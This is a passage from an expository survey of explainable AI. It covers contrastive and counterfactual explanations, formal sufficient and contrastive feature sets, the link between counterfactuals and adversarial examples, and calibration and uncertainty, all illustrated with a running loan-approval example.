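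McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, point out that Miller relied on the original definition of explanation, which Halpern has since changed. In their example, either lightning or a dropped match could set a forest on fire. If the listener doesn't initially know whether there was lightning, a match or a fire, the fire has no explanation under the original definition, while the newer one allows either the lightning or the match as an explanation. In a variant of the example, the original definition adds irrelevant details, such as "lightning and no dropped match". McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's definition inherits these faults, and they offer two corrected versions that keep his basic idea, which is to take part of an explanation of the fact and part of an explanation of the foil, and cite where they differ.

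### Comparing two real cases

A two-case question is simpler because both outcomes happened, so the answer doesn't require an imagined case. The answer pairs a cause of the outcome in one case with a cause of the outcome in the other, again with different values. Suppose the applicant in row 4 asks why the colleague in row 1 got the loan. The answer is "You had no deposit and your colleague had one." It leaves out the colleague's guarantor because the guarantor did not cause the approval. Miller thus requires the counterpart to be a cause of the other outcome, which Lipton left open.

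Miller's test for whether something is a cause uses a counterfactual, even though the question, the foil and the answer contain none. This test is Halpern's version of the but-for test, so to check that the missing deposit caused the refusal, we have to ask what the tool would have done if there had been a deposit.

Lipton sees another connection between such questions and counterfactuals. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we usually want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well. We can't observe that, so we use Jones as a stand-in. The lending tool makes a stand-in less necessary, because anyone who can run it can resubmit the same applicant's form with one answer changed. An applicant who can't run it may have only the colleague to compare with.

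Two-case questions can also be about a change in the model. If the tool approved an application last year and refuses an identical one this year, the rule has changed, and under Miller's general definition the answer can cite that change. People may also ask why two different applicants got the same result. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on two-case questions when he wrote, although there was some demand for it. In a study of AI-assisted diagnosis in intensive care, some clinicians had asked to see past patients with similar symptoms, whatever their diagnosis.

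### Is a counterfactual a contrastive explanation?

Many researchers in explainable AI use "contrastive explanation" to mean a statement of what would have changed the output. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, objects that contrastive explanations are very different from such counterfactual statements. As an example of the confusion, he cites Mittelstadt and colleagues, who describe "How could I alter the data to get outcome X?" as a search for contrastive explanations. For Páez, "Why p rather than q?" requires a factual answer. A counterfactual answers a different question, namely what changes would have brought about q, and he doesn't count that answer as an explanation.

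*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) also calls counterfactual explanations contrastive. It describes a program that explains nurses' work schedules. The scheduler incurs penalties for breaking rules, such as 3 points for splitting up a nurse's days off and more than 5 for leaving a shift short of staff. To explain a decision, the program finds the penalties the scheduler would have incurred in schedules where it acted differently. The resulting explanations have the form "had it not done this, something undesirable would have happened". By Páez's standard, the answer to "Why is Zelda, one of the nurses, on days rather than nights?" is that she prefers days and the scheduler has a rule about her preference.

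One can reply that most methods find the relevant facts by searching for a changed input. A program that tries changes to row 4 soon reaches row 2, which differs only in the deposit. The applicant in row 2 may be imaginary, but "you had no deposit" is a fact about the real applicant in row 4. (Contrastive feature sets, the smallest sets of features that can be changed to change the output, also involve changed inputs.) So the same search can support both contrastive and counterfactual explanations.

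The reply justifies using the method, but not calling it contrastive. An applicant can challenge "you had no deposit" with a bank statement, but can't check "with a deposit, you would have got the loan" against their own papers, because it is a claim about the tool. They may also take it as a promise. Miller, too, says that most methods for answering "why not?" questions are counterfactual rather than contrastive, because they don't explicitly use the difference between fact and foil. He grants that adding this step may be trivial for a programmer, but considers it crucial for helping people understand a decision.

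If a model scores every possible output, one can also explain a contrast without changing the input, by asking what made one output score higher than another. Researchers do this with pairs of candidate words in a language model.

### When nobody states the foil

People usually ask "why?" without saying "rather than what?", so whoever answers has to guess the foil. A wrong guess produces an answer like Sutton's, which is true but unhelpful. Explanation software also relies on a foil, even if its designers never thought of it as a choice. Some methods use the output closest to the actual one, while feature attributions use an implicit foil set by their baseline. For row 4, "the closest other output" is not well defined, because one change leads to approval and another to referral.

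Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people make this guess. They wrote five short scenarios, each in three variations, and divided 200 participants into four groups. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. One group chose which of three contrasts the questioner had in mind, such as Sally turning on the air conditioning instead. A second group, not told what Sally did, chose what could happen next. The other two groups were told what she did. One of them chose the alternative closest to it, and the other chose what could have happened instead.

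The last of these judgements predicted the foil best. It had a correlation of 0.82 with the first group's choices, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. People therefore seem to work out the foil in hindsight, since learning what Sally did changes which alternatives seem likely. If so, a designer who wants to anticipate applicants' questions should ask what people expect once they have seen the refusal, not only what they expected when they applied.

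Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenarios to four language models, 50 times each. The model's most frequent choice of foil matched people's most frequent choice in 12 of 15 scenarios for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. With three options, guessing would match in about 5. Newer models may do better. The models' judgements of what could have happened also did not reliably predict the foils they chose. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. The scenarios were all about people's actions and offered ready-made options, so the results are weaker evidence of how well anyone would guess the foil of a question about a loan.

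Because there are only three outputs, the lender can avoid guessing by answering both possible questions in the refusal letter. That is impractical for a system with hundreds of outputs.

### Predicting what the user expected

Another approach is to predict the answer a person would probably have given and use it as the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* tested this with 628 online participants, who chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional people. The foils came from a simple model trained on choices that other laypeople had made without help. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the simulated AI suggested pilates, and the predicted human choice was resistance training. The contrastive explanation presented resistance training as possibly better for building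 muscle, then focused on flexibility. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including that it is low-intensity and done indoors and in groups.

The method compares two outputs for the same person, so it needs no changed input. For each consideration $c$, such as flexibility or intensity, it calculates

$$\Delta_c = w_c\,\big[g_c(\text{person}, \text{fact}) - g_c(\text{person}, \text{foil})\big].$$

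Here $g_c$ measures how well an exercise suits the person in that respect, and $w_c$ is a weight learned from an exercise scientist's rankings. A positive $\Delta_c$ favours the AI's suggestion, a negative one favours the foil, and the explanation leaves out any respect in which $\Delta_c$ is zero. GPT-4 then put the result into sentences.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of support, then five more alone. The table gives their average scores on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

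| Support on the 14 middle questions | Correct on the last five |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| AI with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
| AI contrasted with a random exercise | 41% |
| AI contrasted with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| AI contrasted with the predicted human choice | 47% |

Participants who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations. How much of this came from choosing the right foil is less clear, because the advantage over a random exercise was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that even a random exercise was often a sensible choice for the participant. The comparison with no AI also somewhat favors the explanations, because the researchers excluded very low scorers only from the groups with AI support.

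Using a participant's own choice as the foil removes the need to predict one. This did not lead to significantly more or less learning than using the predicted foil, but people liked it less. Those who had to choose first and then read why the AI's suggestion was better felt less competent and less free in their decisions than those who saw the predicted foil.

The contrastive explanations did not make people better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The simulated AI was wrong on 4 of the 14 questions, and participants followed its bad advice 58% of the time, whether they saw a predicted foil or a one-sided explanation. The experiment's design may be partly responsible, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too, and usually worse. The explanation therefore gave people reasons to prefer one wrong answer to another.

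## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the output

"If you had had a deposit, the tool would have approved you" describes an application that the person in row 4 never made. Around 1970, Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed an account of what makes such statements true, and researchers in explainable AI mostly rely on it. On their account, "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in the closest possible worlds in which A holds, those that differ least from the actual world.

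We can apply this to the lending tool by treating each row as a possible world and measuring the distance between two rows by the number of answers on which they differ. Of the four rows with a deposit, row 2 differs from row 4 only in the deposit, while rows 1, 5 and 6 differ in two or three answers. The tool approves the applicant in row 2, so the statement is true. It remains true even though the tool refuses the applicant in row 6, who has a deposit but no job, because row 6 is further from row 4 than row 2 is.

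The account depends on which possible worlds count as close. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) summarises Lewis's guidelines, under which close worlds keep the same laws of nature, avoid widespread breaches of them, and match the actual facts for as long as possible. Lewis admitted that similarity was the weak point of the theory. Programmers have to define similarity precisely, because a program has to compute the distance between two inputs as a number.

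### Searching for the nearest input

Stalnaker and Lewis start from a condition and ask what would have followed, whereas someone explaining a refusal starts from the outcome the applicant wanted and looks for a condition that would have led to it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a search a computer can carry out. In their example, a bank refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. The applicant learns something they can check or try to change, and the bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

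The search looks for an input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the actual input, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the output the person wanted. The first term is large when the model's output for $x'$ is far from $y'$. The second is the distance between $x'$ and $x$. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term. The program finds the best $x'$ for a small $\lambda$, then increases $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

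The search for a counterfactual works like model training, except that it adjusts the input instead of the model's parameters, so the same software can do both.

The program improves $x'$ in small steps, so it can get stuck at an input that no small step improves, even though a closer one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) argues that such searches can't guarantee finding the nearest input. It describes how to instead write the model and the distance as logical formulas and give them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together.

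### What counts as near

In one of their tests, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one student, whose predicted grade was slightly below average, the answer changed with the distance measure:

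| Search | Race (coded 0 or 1) | Exam score | Grade average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual student | 0 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Straight-line distance | −0.65 | 30.7 | 3.7 |
| Same, with race limited to 0 or 1 | 0 | 31.2 | 4.4 |
| Same, with each feature scaled by its usual spread | 0 | 33.0 | 3.3 |

Three searches on the same model gave different counterfactuals for the student. The first changed the student's race to −0.65, a meaningless value. The second limited race to its two real values, but raised the grade average to 4.4, when American averages normally stop at 4.0. Exam scores vary over a much wider range than grade averages, yet a one-point change in either counted equally in the search. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation corrected this, and the third counterfactual changed only the exam score, which it raised.

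The distance measure also affects how many features change. Suppose an applicant could get approval by improving either two features by 1 unit each or one feature by 1.5 units. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance squares the changes before adding them, so the first option has a distance of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ and the second 1.5, and the search changes both features. Manhattan distance adds the changes without squaring them, which gives distances of 2 and 1.5, so the search changes only one feature. Wachter and colleagues used Manhattan distance on a diabetes model with ten inputs and got explanations short enough to read out, such as the insulin level at which one woman's risk score would have been 0.51.

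Short explanations are easier to understand, but a counterfactual that changes only a few features can still describe an impossible person. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) describes a counterfactual that changes a single feature from 3 years to 15, which implies that the applicant had credit at the age of six. To avoid such results, researchers limit each feature to its range in the training data or penalize inputs that are far from every real case. Some also avoid inputs about which the model is uncertain.

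Requiring a plausible input can make the search pass over the nearest one. Suppose hardly any past applicants had a deposit without also having a guarantor. A search for approval might then reject row 2 as unrealistic and return row 1, and the applicant would hear that they needed both. The tool does approve row 1, but the guarantor plays no part in that approval. Freiesleben makes the same point with gender. If an alternative input changes the applicant's gender as well as something that matters, gender will look like a cause of the refusal. The nearest input has no such unnecessary changes, provided that each change adds to the distance.

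Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out another kind of realism by treating the features as independent. Their search ignores that a higher income also raises savings, which is why the two income figures differed in Beckers's loan example. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, where a typing error in one box does not alter the others. This is a good defence for someone checking a file, but a weaker one for someone planning what to do next, whose changes will affect other features.

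Even a perfect distance measure can leave several equally near counterfactuals. Rows 2 and 3 are equally near to row 4, so distance gives no reason to prefer the deposit over the guarantor. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Some propose showing the person several counterfactuals, and others propose choosing the most relevant one, but Freiesleben considers the question open.

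### When the nearest input is an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that resembles an ordinary one but that a model gets wrong, usually because somebody has altered it for that purpose. In one case, an image classifier classified a 3-D printed turtle as a rifle. Attackers look for a small change that alters the output, which is much the same problem as finding a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues noticed this and called such an altered image "a counterfactual by a different name".

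Freiesleben shows how much counterfactuals can differ, using the example of a postal service whose model classifies handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. One counterfactual shows that the model relies on the line at the lower left to distinguish a 6 from a 5, as a person would. In another, adding a few scattered dots around a 0 makes the model classify it as a 5. Both correctly describe a change that would have altered the output. The second gives the postal service no reason for the original classification that a person would recognise, but it does reveal a fault that an attacker could exploit.

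A search that starts from a 0 and looks for the nearest input that the model calls a 5 will probably stop at a slightly spoiled 0 that the model misreads. The image has 784 pixel values, and almost every way of setting them produces something unlike any training image. The model was never corrected on such inputs, so its outputs there are unreliable. The search is likely to reach one of them long before it reaches a real 5, because real 0s and real 5s are far apart.

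According to Freiesleben, counterfactuals for loans are usually not adversarial because tables of loan data have fewer features, with simpler relations among them, and because methods for such data tend to change only one or two features and stay close to real cases. They can still be adversarial, however. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to have two more pets than they do, if the model uses the number of pets and the bank never checks.

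Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that they are formally equivalent and differ in meaning. Income is a concept people have, so "a higher income" explains something to them, whereas a list of 784 pixel changes does not. Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. One could still find the nearest image that it classifies as a 9 instead of a 3, and that image would be a counterfactual. But the classifier would have no adversarial examples, because it would never misclassify an image.

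Freiesleben therefore defines counterfactuals and adversarial examples separately. A counterfactual to $x$ is the nearest input with a different output, whether or not that output is correct. An adversarial example is any input within some chosen distance of $x$ that gets a different, incorrect output. The distinction is sound, but applying it requires knowing the correct output. That is easy for an image of a 0 with added dots, which is still plainly a 0, but nobody can see whether a loan applicant who borrowed the deposit from a brother will repay. If the applicant would not repay, the application with the deposit is both a counterfactual that explains the refusal and an adversarial example that is wrongly approved.

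The methods in use for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples overlap heavily. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent. It also proves limits on how far apart their solutions can be and checks these limits on real data.

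Adversarial changes may also explain more than they seem to. Freiesleben reports a theory by Ilyas and colleagues that these changes exploit patterns in the training data that predict the right answer but people don't notice. If that is correct, the dots around the 0 show what the model relies on, and the explanation fails only because people can't make sense of it.

### Sufficient reasons, contrastive feature sets and closest worlds

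A nearest input is a single case. Researchers in formal explainable AI use logic to prove statements about all the inputs a model could receive. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares three kinds of explanation in this way. Its running example has the same structure as the lending tool if we count both approval and referral as "not refused".

Write $v$ for the applicant's actual values and $c$ for the output "refuse". A set of features $\alpha$ is enough for the refusal if

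$$f(x) = c \;\text{ for every input } x \text{ with } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in \alpha.$$

A sufficient reason (AXp) is such a set with nothing unnecessary in it. For row 4, the only one is {no deposit, no guarantor}. The tool refuses everyone with those two answers (rows 4 and 8). Neither answer is enough by itself, as rows 2 and 3 show.

A set of features $\beta$ allows a different output if

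$$f(x) \neq c \;\text{ for at least one input } x \text{ with } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin \beta.$$

A contrastive feature set (CXp) is a set of this kind that no longer qualifies if any feature is removed. Row 4 has two, {deposit} and {guarantor}, because changing either answer changes the output from "refuse" and changing the job does not. Despite the name, this definition doesn't need a foil, because any output other than "refuse" will do.

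The third kind, the closest-world counterfactual, follows Stalnaker and Lewis. We find the smallest number of input changes that leads to a different output, list every input that many changes away with a different output, and join the results with "or". For row 4, one change is enough, and it leads to row 2 or row 3. The counterfactual is therefore "if there had been a deposit or a guarantor, the tool would not have refused".

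The three differ in which cases they cover. A sufficient reason fixes the output for all applicants who share the listed values, however far they are from the original applicant. A contrastive feature set needs only one case in which the output changes. A closest-world counterfactual covers all the nearest cases that satisfy its condition, but not more distant ones, such as the applicant in row 6.

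### Computing one kind from the other

Sufficient reasons and contrastive feature sets determine each other through hitting-set duality. Each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive feature set, and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. The same holds with the two swapped.

Every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive feature set. If the two had no feature in common, we could change the output by changing only the features in the contrastive set, leaving every value in the sufficient reason the same. This is impossible because those values guarantee the output.

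In row 4, a set that overlaps with both {deposit} and {guarantor} has to contain both features, which gives the sufficient reason {deposit, guarantor}. Conversely, the smallest sets that overlap with {deposit, guarantor} are {deposit} and {guarantor}. Row 1 is a better test because it has two sufficient reasons for not being refused, {job, deposit} and {guarantor}. A set that overlaps with both must contain the guarantor and one of the other two features, so the contrastive feature sets are {job, guarantor} and {deposit, guarantor}. These are also the joint causes for row 1 under Halpern's modified definition.

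Because of this duality, a program that has found all the explanations of one kind can derive all those of the other kind without querying the model again.

### A deposit of three sizes

When features are yes-or-no, a counterfactual explanation only needs to name the feature to change, because that feature has only one other value. Suppose instead that the deposit can be none, small or large, and that the tool approves only applicants with a job and a large deposit. The applicant in row 4 still has a job, no deposit and no guarantor.

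Their sufficient reason is still {no deposit, no guarantor}, and the contrastive feature sets are still {deposit} and {guarantor}. But {deposit} is now less informative because, although changing the deposit can lead to approval, the tool will refuse them again if they save up only a small one.

The closest-world counterfactual does better because it includes the new values, as in "if there had been a large deposit or a guarantor". But when a model has many features, each with many possible values, the list of nearest inputs can run to thousands, and the program has to find them all before it can join them with "or".

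Ignatiev and colleagues propose a compromise, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation (CFXp). It has three parts:

- the features that change
- their new values
- the features that must keep their actual values, which the researchers call the support

The new output is guaranteed whatever values the other features take. For our applicant, one such explanation is: "With a large deposit, and as long as you still had a job, the tool would have approved you, with or without a guarantor." The job belongs to the support because the tool refuses a person who has a large deposit but neither a job nor a guarantor.

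The guarantor gives a second explanation. If the applicant only wants to avoid refusal, a guarantor is enough and nothing else has to stay the same. If they want a referral, the deposit must still be missing, because an applicant with a job and a large deposit is approved instead.

A program finds a conjunctive counterfactual in two stages. First, it lets every feature change, then fixes the features at their actual values one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if a different output is still possible. The features left free form a contrastive feature set, here {deposit}. This stage also produces an input that shows the change, here a job, a large deposit and no guarantor. In the second stage, the program searches for a sufficient reason for the new output by testing which features of this input can vary. An applicant without a job could be refused, so the job stays fixed. Approval is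 certain with or without a guarantor, so that feature can vary. The features still fixed, apart from the deposit, are the support, here {job}.

The second stage never needs to test the deposit. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the new output always has a sufficient reason that includes all the changed features. They also prove that conjunctive counterfactuals change the same smallest sets of features as formal contrastive explanations. Conjunctive counterfactuals also give the new values and the support, which together provide the guarantee.

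### How the formal methods performed

Ignatiev and colleagues tested conjunctive counterfactuals on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features each. The models they explained were ensembles of decision trees and small neural networks.

On the tree ensembles, the program that lists all the closest worlds had not finished after five minutes for 428 of the predictions. When it did finish, it found a median of 19 closest worlds, and in one case 17,697. The new method finished every time, in a median of half a second. It usually changed one feature and held seven others fixed.

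They also ran three methods that return a single changed input: DiCE, which looks for varied counterfactuals; Growing Spheres, which samples inputs at increasing distances from the original; and the Wachter search. The table gives the average number of features each method changed.

| Method | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive counterfactual | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 |
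| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Wachter search | 20.6 | 20.1 |

The guarantee therefore did not generally require extra changes. The Wachter search compares poorly here partly because it minimised the total size of the changes rather than their number, and Ignatiev and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking. But it also failed to produce a valid counterfactual for 8% of the predictions by tree ensembles and 11% of those by neural networks. For 99% of the inputs the search found for tree ensembles, the program could guarantee the new output without at least one of the changed features, and on average it could drop about half of them.

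How useful the guarantee is depends on how many features it leaves free. For tree ensembles, an average of 58% of features were free, but this includes features the model never uses. One ensemble used only one of its 58 features. Among the features the models used, 49% were free.

For neural networks the average was only 17%, and about a fifth of the explanations left no feature free, so each covered only one input, as an ordinary counterfactual does. Choosing the new values more carefully raised the average to 22% and cut the share of single-input explanations to 12%. Even then, the median explanation held 16 features fixed, which is a lot to list in a letter. The networks were also tiny, with at most 1,121 parameters, so the experiments do not show that the method would work on a large one.

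### What a counterfactual explanation can be required to do

A person might want a counterfactual explanation to exist for every decision, to be certain to work, and to refer only to facts already in their file. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) study which of these wishes can be met together. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values and state nine axioms that a method might satisfy.

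| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | There is at least one explanation for every input. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same output get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values from the actual input. |
| Coreness | It contains only values that every input with this output has. |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing exactly these values always changes the output, whatever the new values are. |
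| Novelty | It contains no values from the actual input. |
| Strong Validity | No input with these values gets the original output. |
| Weak Validity | Putting these values into the actual input changes the output. |

A method that always gives a non-empty explanation obviously can't satisfy both Feasibility and Novelty, since Feasibility allows only values from the actual input and Novelty forbids them. Amgoud and Cooper prove seven such impossibility results.

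Less obviously, no method can satisfy Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity together. The counterexample has one feature with two values and another with three, and we can reproduce it by removing guarantors from the lending tool. The tool now approves people with a job and a large deposit and refuses everyone else. Suppose an applicant has a job and no deposit. We can't point to any part of their file and say, "if this had been different in any way, the tool would have approved you", because losing the job wouldn't help and changing the deposit would help only if it became large.

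The missing deposit is not a valid explanation, because a small deposit also leads to refusal. The job is not one either, because the applicant would still be refused without it. The two together also fail, because someone with no job and a large deposit is refused too. These are all the non-empty parts of the file, and an empty explanation changes nothing, so a method that requires both Feasibility and Sceptical Validity must sometimes give no explanation. If all the features were yes-or-no, the missing deposit would have been an explanation for this applicant.

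Amgoud and Cooper then show that different combinations of axioms lead to five types of counterfactual explanation. Two are "necessary reasons", which name present values whose absence would have changed the output. The other three are "sufficient reasons", which here name values that would have been sufficient for a *different* output, whereas an AXp is sufficient for the actual one. The table applies all five to row 4 of the original lending tool and leaves out longer explanations that contain the ones shown.

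| Type | What it identifies | For the refusal in row 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that every refused applicant has | no guarantor |
| Local necessary | Values of this applicant such that any change to them would have prevented refusal | no deposit; no guarantor |
| Global sufficient | Values that rule out refusal for anyone | a job and a deposit; a guarantor |
| Sceptical sufficient | Values new to this applicant that rule out refusal for anyone | a guarantor |
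| Credulous sufficient | New values that would have prevented refusal in this applicant's case | a deposit; a guarantor |

The deposit is a credulous reason because it would have helped this applicant. It is not a sceptical one, because the tool refuses the applicant in row 6 despite their deposit.

Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons. The Wachter search does, as does every other method they examined that picks the closest input. These methods differ only in how they rank the candidates. Credulous reasons have the advantage that at least one always exists if the model has more than one output, but they guarantee a different output only if everything else about the applicant stays the same.

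Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better because they are shorter and usually fewer. They cite psychological findings that people like concise explanations, but did not test the five types on anyone. An applicant with a large gap in their file may care more about what would fill it than about brevity, and necessary reasons don't include that information. Amgoud and Cooper are more critical of contrastive feature sets when features have more than two values. They consider these sets useless to a human user because the sets guarantee only that some change would alter the output, without identifying that change.

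The conjunctive counterfactual answers that objection. In the terms of the table, "a large deposit, as long as you still had a job" is a global sufficient reason, since nobody with both is refused. It also separates the large deposit, which would be new to the applicant, from the job, which they already have. The large deposit alone is a credulous reason, and an ordinary counterfactual leaves the job condition unstated.

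The amount of computation required may help to explain why so few methods offer such guarantees. To check a credulous reason, a program puts the new values into the applicant's file and runs the model once. To check that certain values rule out refusal for everyone, it has to account for every combination of the other features' values, and 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this second check is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. The conjunctive method could finish in seconds on small models because solvers avoid going through the inputs one by one.

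## Epistemic explanations: how far the output can be relied on

A proof that the lending tool never refuses anyone with a job and a large deposit establishes how the tool behaves, but not whether the lender is right to expect the applicant in row 4 to default. Suppose the lender's model also estimates an 80% chance of default. An epistemic explanation shows the applicant how reliable that estimate is.

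### Other meanings of "epistemic"

Researchers use "epistemic", from the Greek word for knowledge, in several ways. In machine learning, "epistemic uncertainty" usually means uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and that more data could reduce. *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) also applies the term to the difficulty people have in understanding how a black-box model works, which more training data would not ease.

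The philosopher Wesley Salmon used the word "epistemic" for the view, which he associated with Carl Hempel, that an explanation is an argument showing that an event was to be expected, given the laws of nature and the circumstances. Salmon preferred the view that an explanation shows how an event fits into the world's network of causes.

A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, and we can turn it into an argument that a storm will come. But it doesn't explain the storm. Low air pressure is part of the reason why the storm occurs, and it also makes the barometer fall. Aristotle drew the same distinction between a reason to believe something and the reason why it is so. He argued that we can infer that the planets are near from the fact that they don't twinkle, but that their nearness is what explains the lack of twinkling.

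A missing deposit may give a lender reason to expect default even if it doesn't cause the default, just as a falling barometer gives reason to expect a storm without causing it. An epistemic explanation gives reasons of this kind, so we should judge it by the quality of the evidence. A barometer with a long and accurate record deserves more confidence than a new one from an unknown maker.

### Calibration

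If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the borrowers to whom it gives an 80% chance of default will default. We can check this by counting the defaults in that group, but not by looking at a single borrower, who either defaults or doesn't.

*Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) gives a formal definition. Let $Y$ be 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, and let $P$ be the probability the model gives. The model is perfectly calibrated if

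$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid P) = P,$$

which means that among cases with the same stated probability, the outcome occurs at exactly that rate.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 10% of all borrowers default, a model that outputs 10% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish high-risk borrowers from low-risk ones. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the figure reflects a particular person's risk. Of the borrowers given an 80% risk of default, half might be students, 60% of whom default, and half retired people, who all default.

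### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose that one lender's 80% comes from five past borrowers like the applicant, four of whom defaulted, and another lender's comes from 500, of whom 400 defaulted. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express how precisely a sample fixes a rate, shows how much these two figures differ. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ cases, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

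with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the first lender the interval runs from about 38% to 96%, and for the second from about 76% to 83%. The first lender can't rule out that most such borrowers repay.

This is epistemic uncertainty, and more records reduce it. Even if the second lender knew that the rate was exactly 80%, it could not tell whether this applicant would be among the 20% who repay. That remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. *All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability* (Sokol and Hüllermeier, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin. More tosses show more precisely whether the coin is biased, but they don't help anyone predict the next toss.

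They add that a new feature can sometimes reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If the lender asked about health, it might distinguish some borrowers who now look the same. But epistemic uncertainty would increase, because the lender would have fewer past cases of each kind to learn from.

For complicated models, researchers often estimate the two by training an ensemble, a collection of $z$ models that differ in their training samples or starting values. Write $h_i(x)$ for the probabilities that model $i$ gives for input $x$, and ENT for entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 for a fifty-fifty chance and 0 for a certainty. Then

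$$\text{total} = \mathrm{ENT}\Big(\frac{1}{z}\sum_i h_i(x)\Big), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{z}\sum_i \mathrm{ENT}\big(h_i(x)\big),$$

and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose two models both give the applicant a 50% chance of default. The total uncertainty is 1, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1, but all the uncertainty is epistemic because neither prediction is uncertain by itself. An applicant who hears only "50%" can't tell these cases apart.

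These estimates depend on assumptions about the model. Sokol and Hüllermeier point out that in a linear model, an output becomes more certain the further the input lies from the boundary between the two classes, even where there are no data. For example, an applicant with ten times the income of anyone in the records would get a very confident output. A complete epistemic explanation would therefore need to mention the type of model as well as the number of past cases.

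### Venn-Abers calibration

Many models are badly calibrated, and researchers correct their outputs using past cases that they kept out of training. Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej introduced one such method in *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012). It produces two probabilities instead of one. For a new loan applicant, the version in common use works as follows:

1. Train the model on some of the past loans. Use it to score the other loans, which form the calibration set, and the new applicant.
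2. Add the applicant to the calibration set as if they had repaid. Fit a curve that converts scores into default rates and never falls as the score rises (a method called isotonic regression). Read off the rate at the applicant's score. This is the lower probability.
3. Do the same as if the applicant had defaulted. This gives the higher probability.

If the calibration set consists of five borrowers with the applicant's score, four of whom defaulted, the lower probability is 4/6 (67%) and the higher is 5/6 (83%). With 400 defaults among 500 borrowers, these probabilities are 79.8% and 80.0%. The interval is narrow when one more record would barely change the estimate.

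To get a single value, one can combine the two:

$$p = \frac{\text{high}}{1 - \text{low} + \text{high}}.$$

An interval from 0.70 to 0.90 gives $0.90 / 1.20 = 0.75$. This is closer to a fifty-fifty chance than the midpoint, 0.80, so the formula makes the estimate more cautious when the interval is wide. For the lender with five records, the formula gives 5/7, or 71%, which is the rate we would get by adding one imaginary default and one imaginary repayment to the file.

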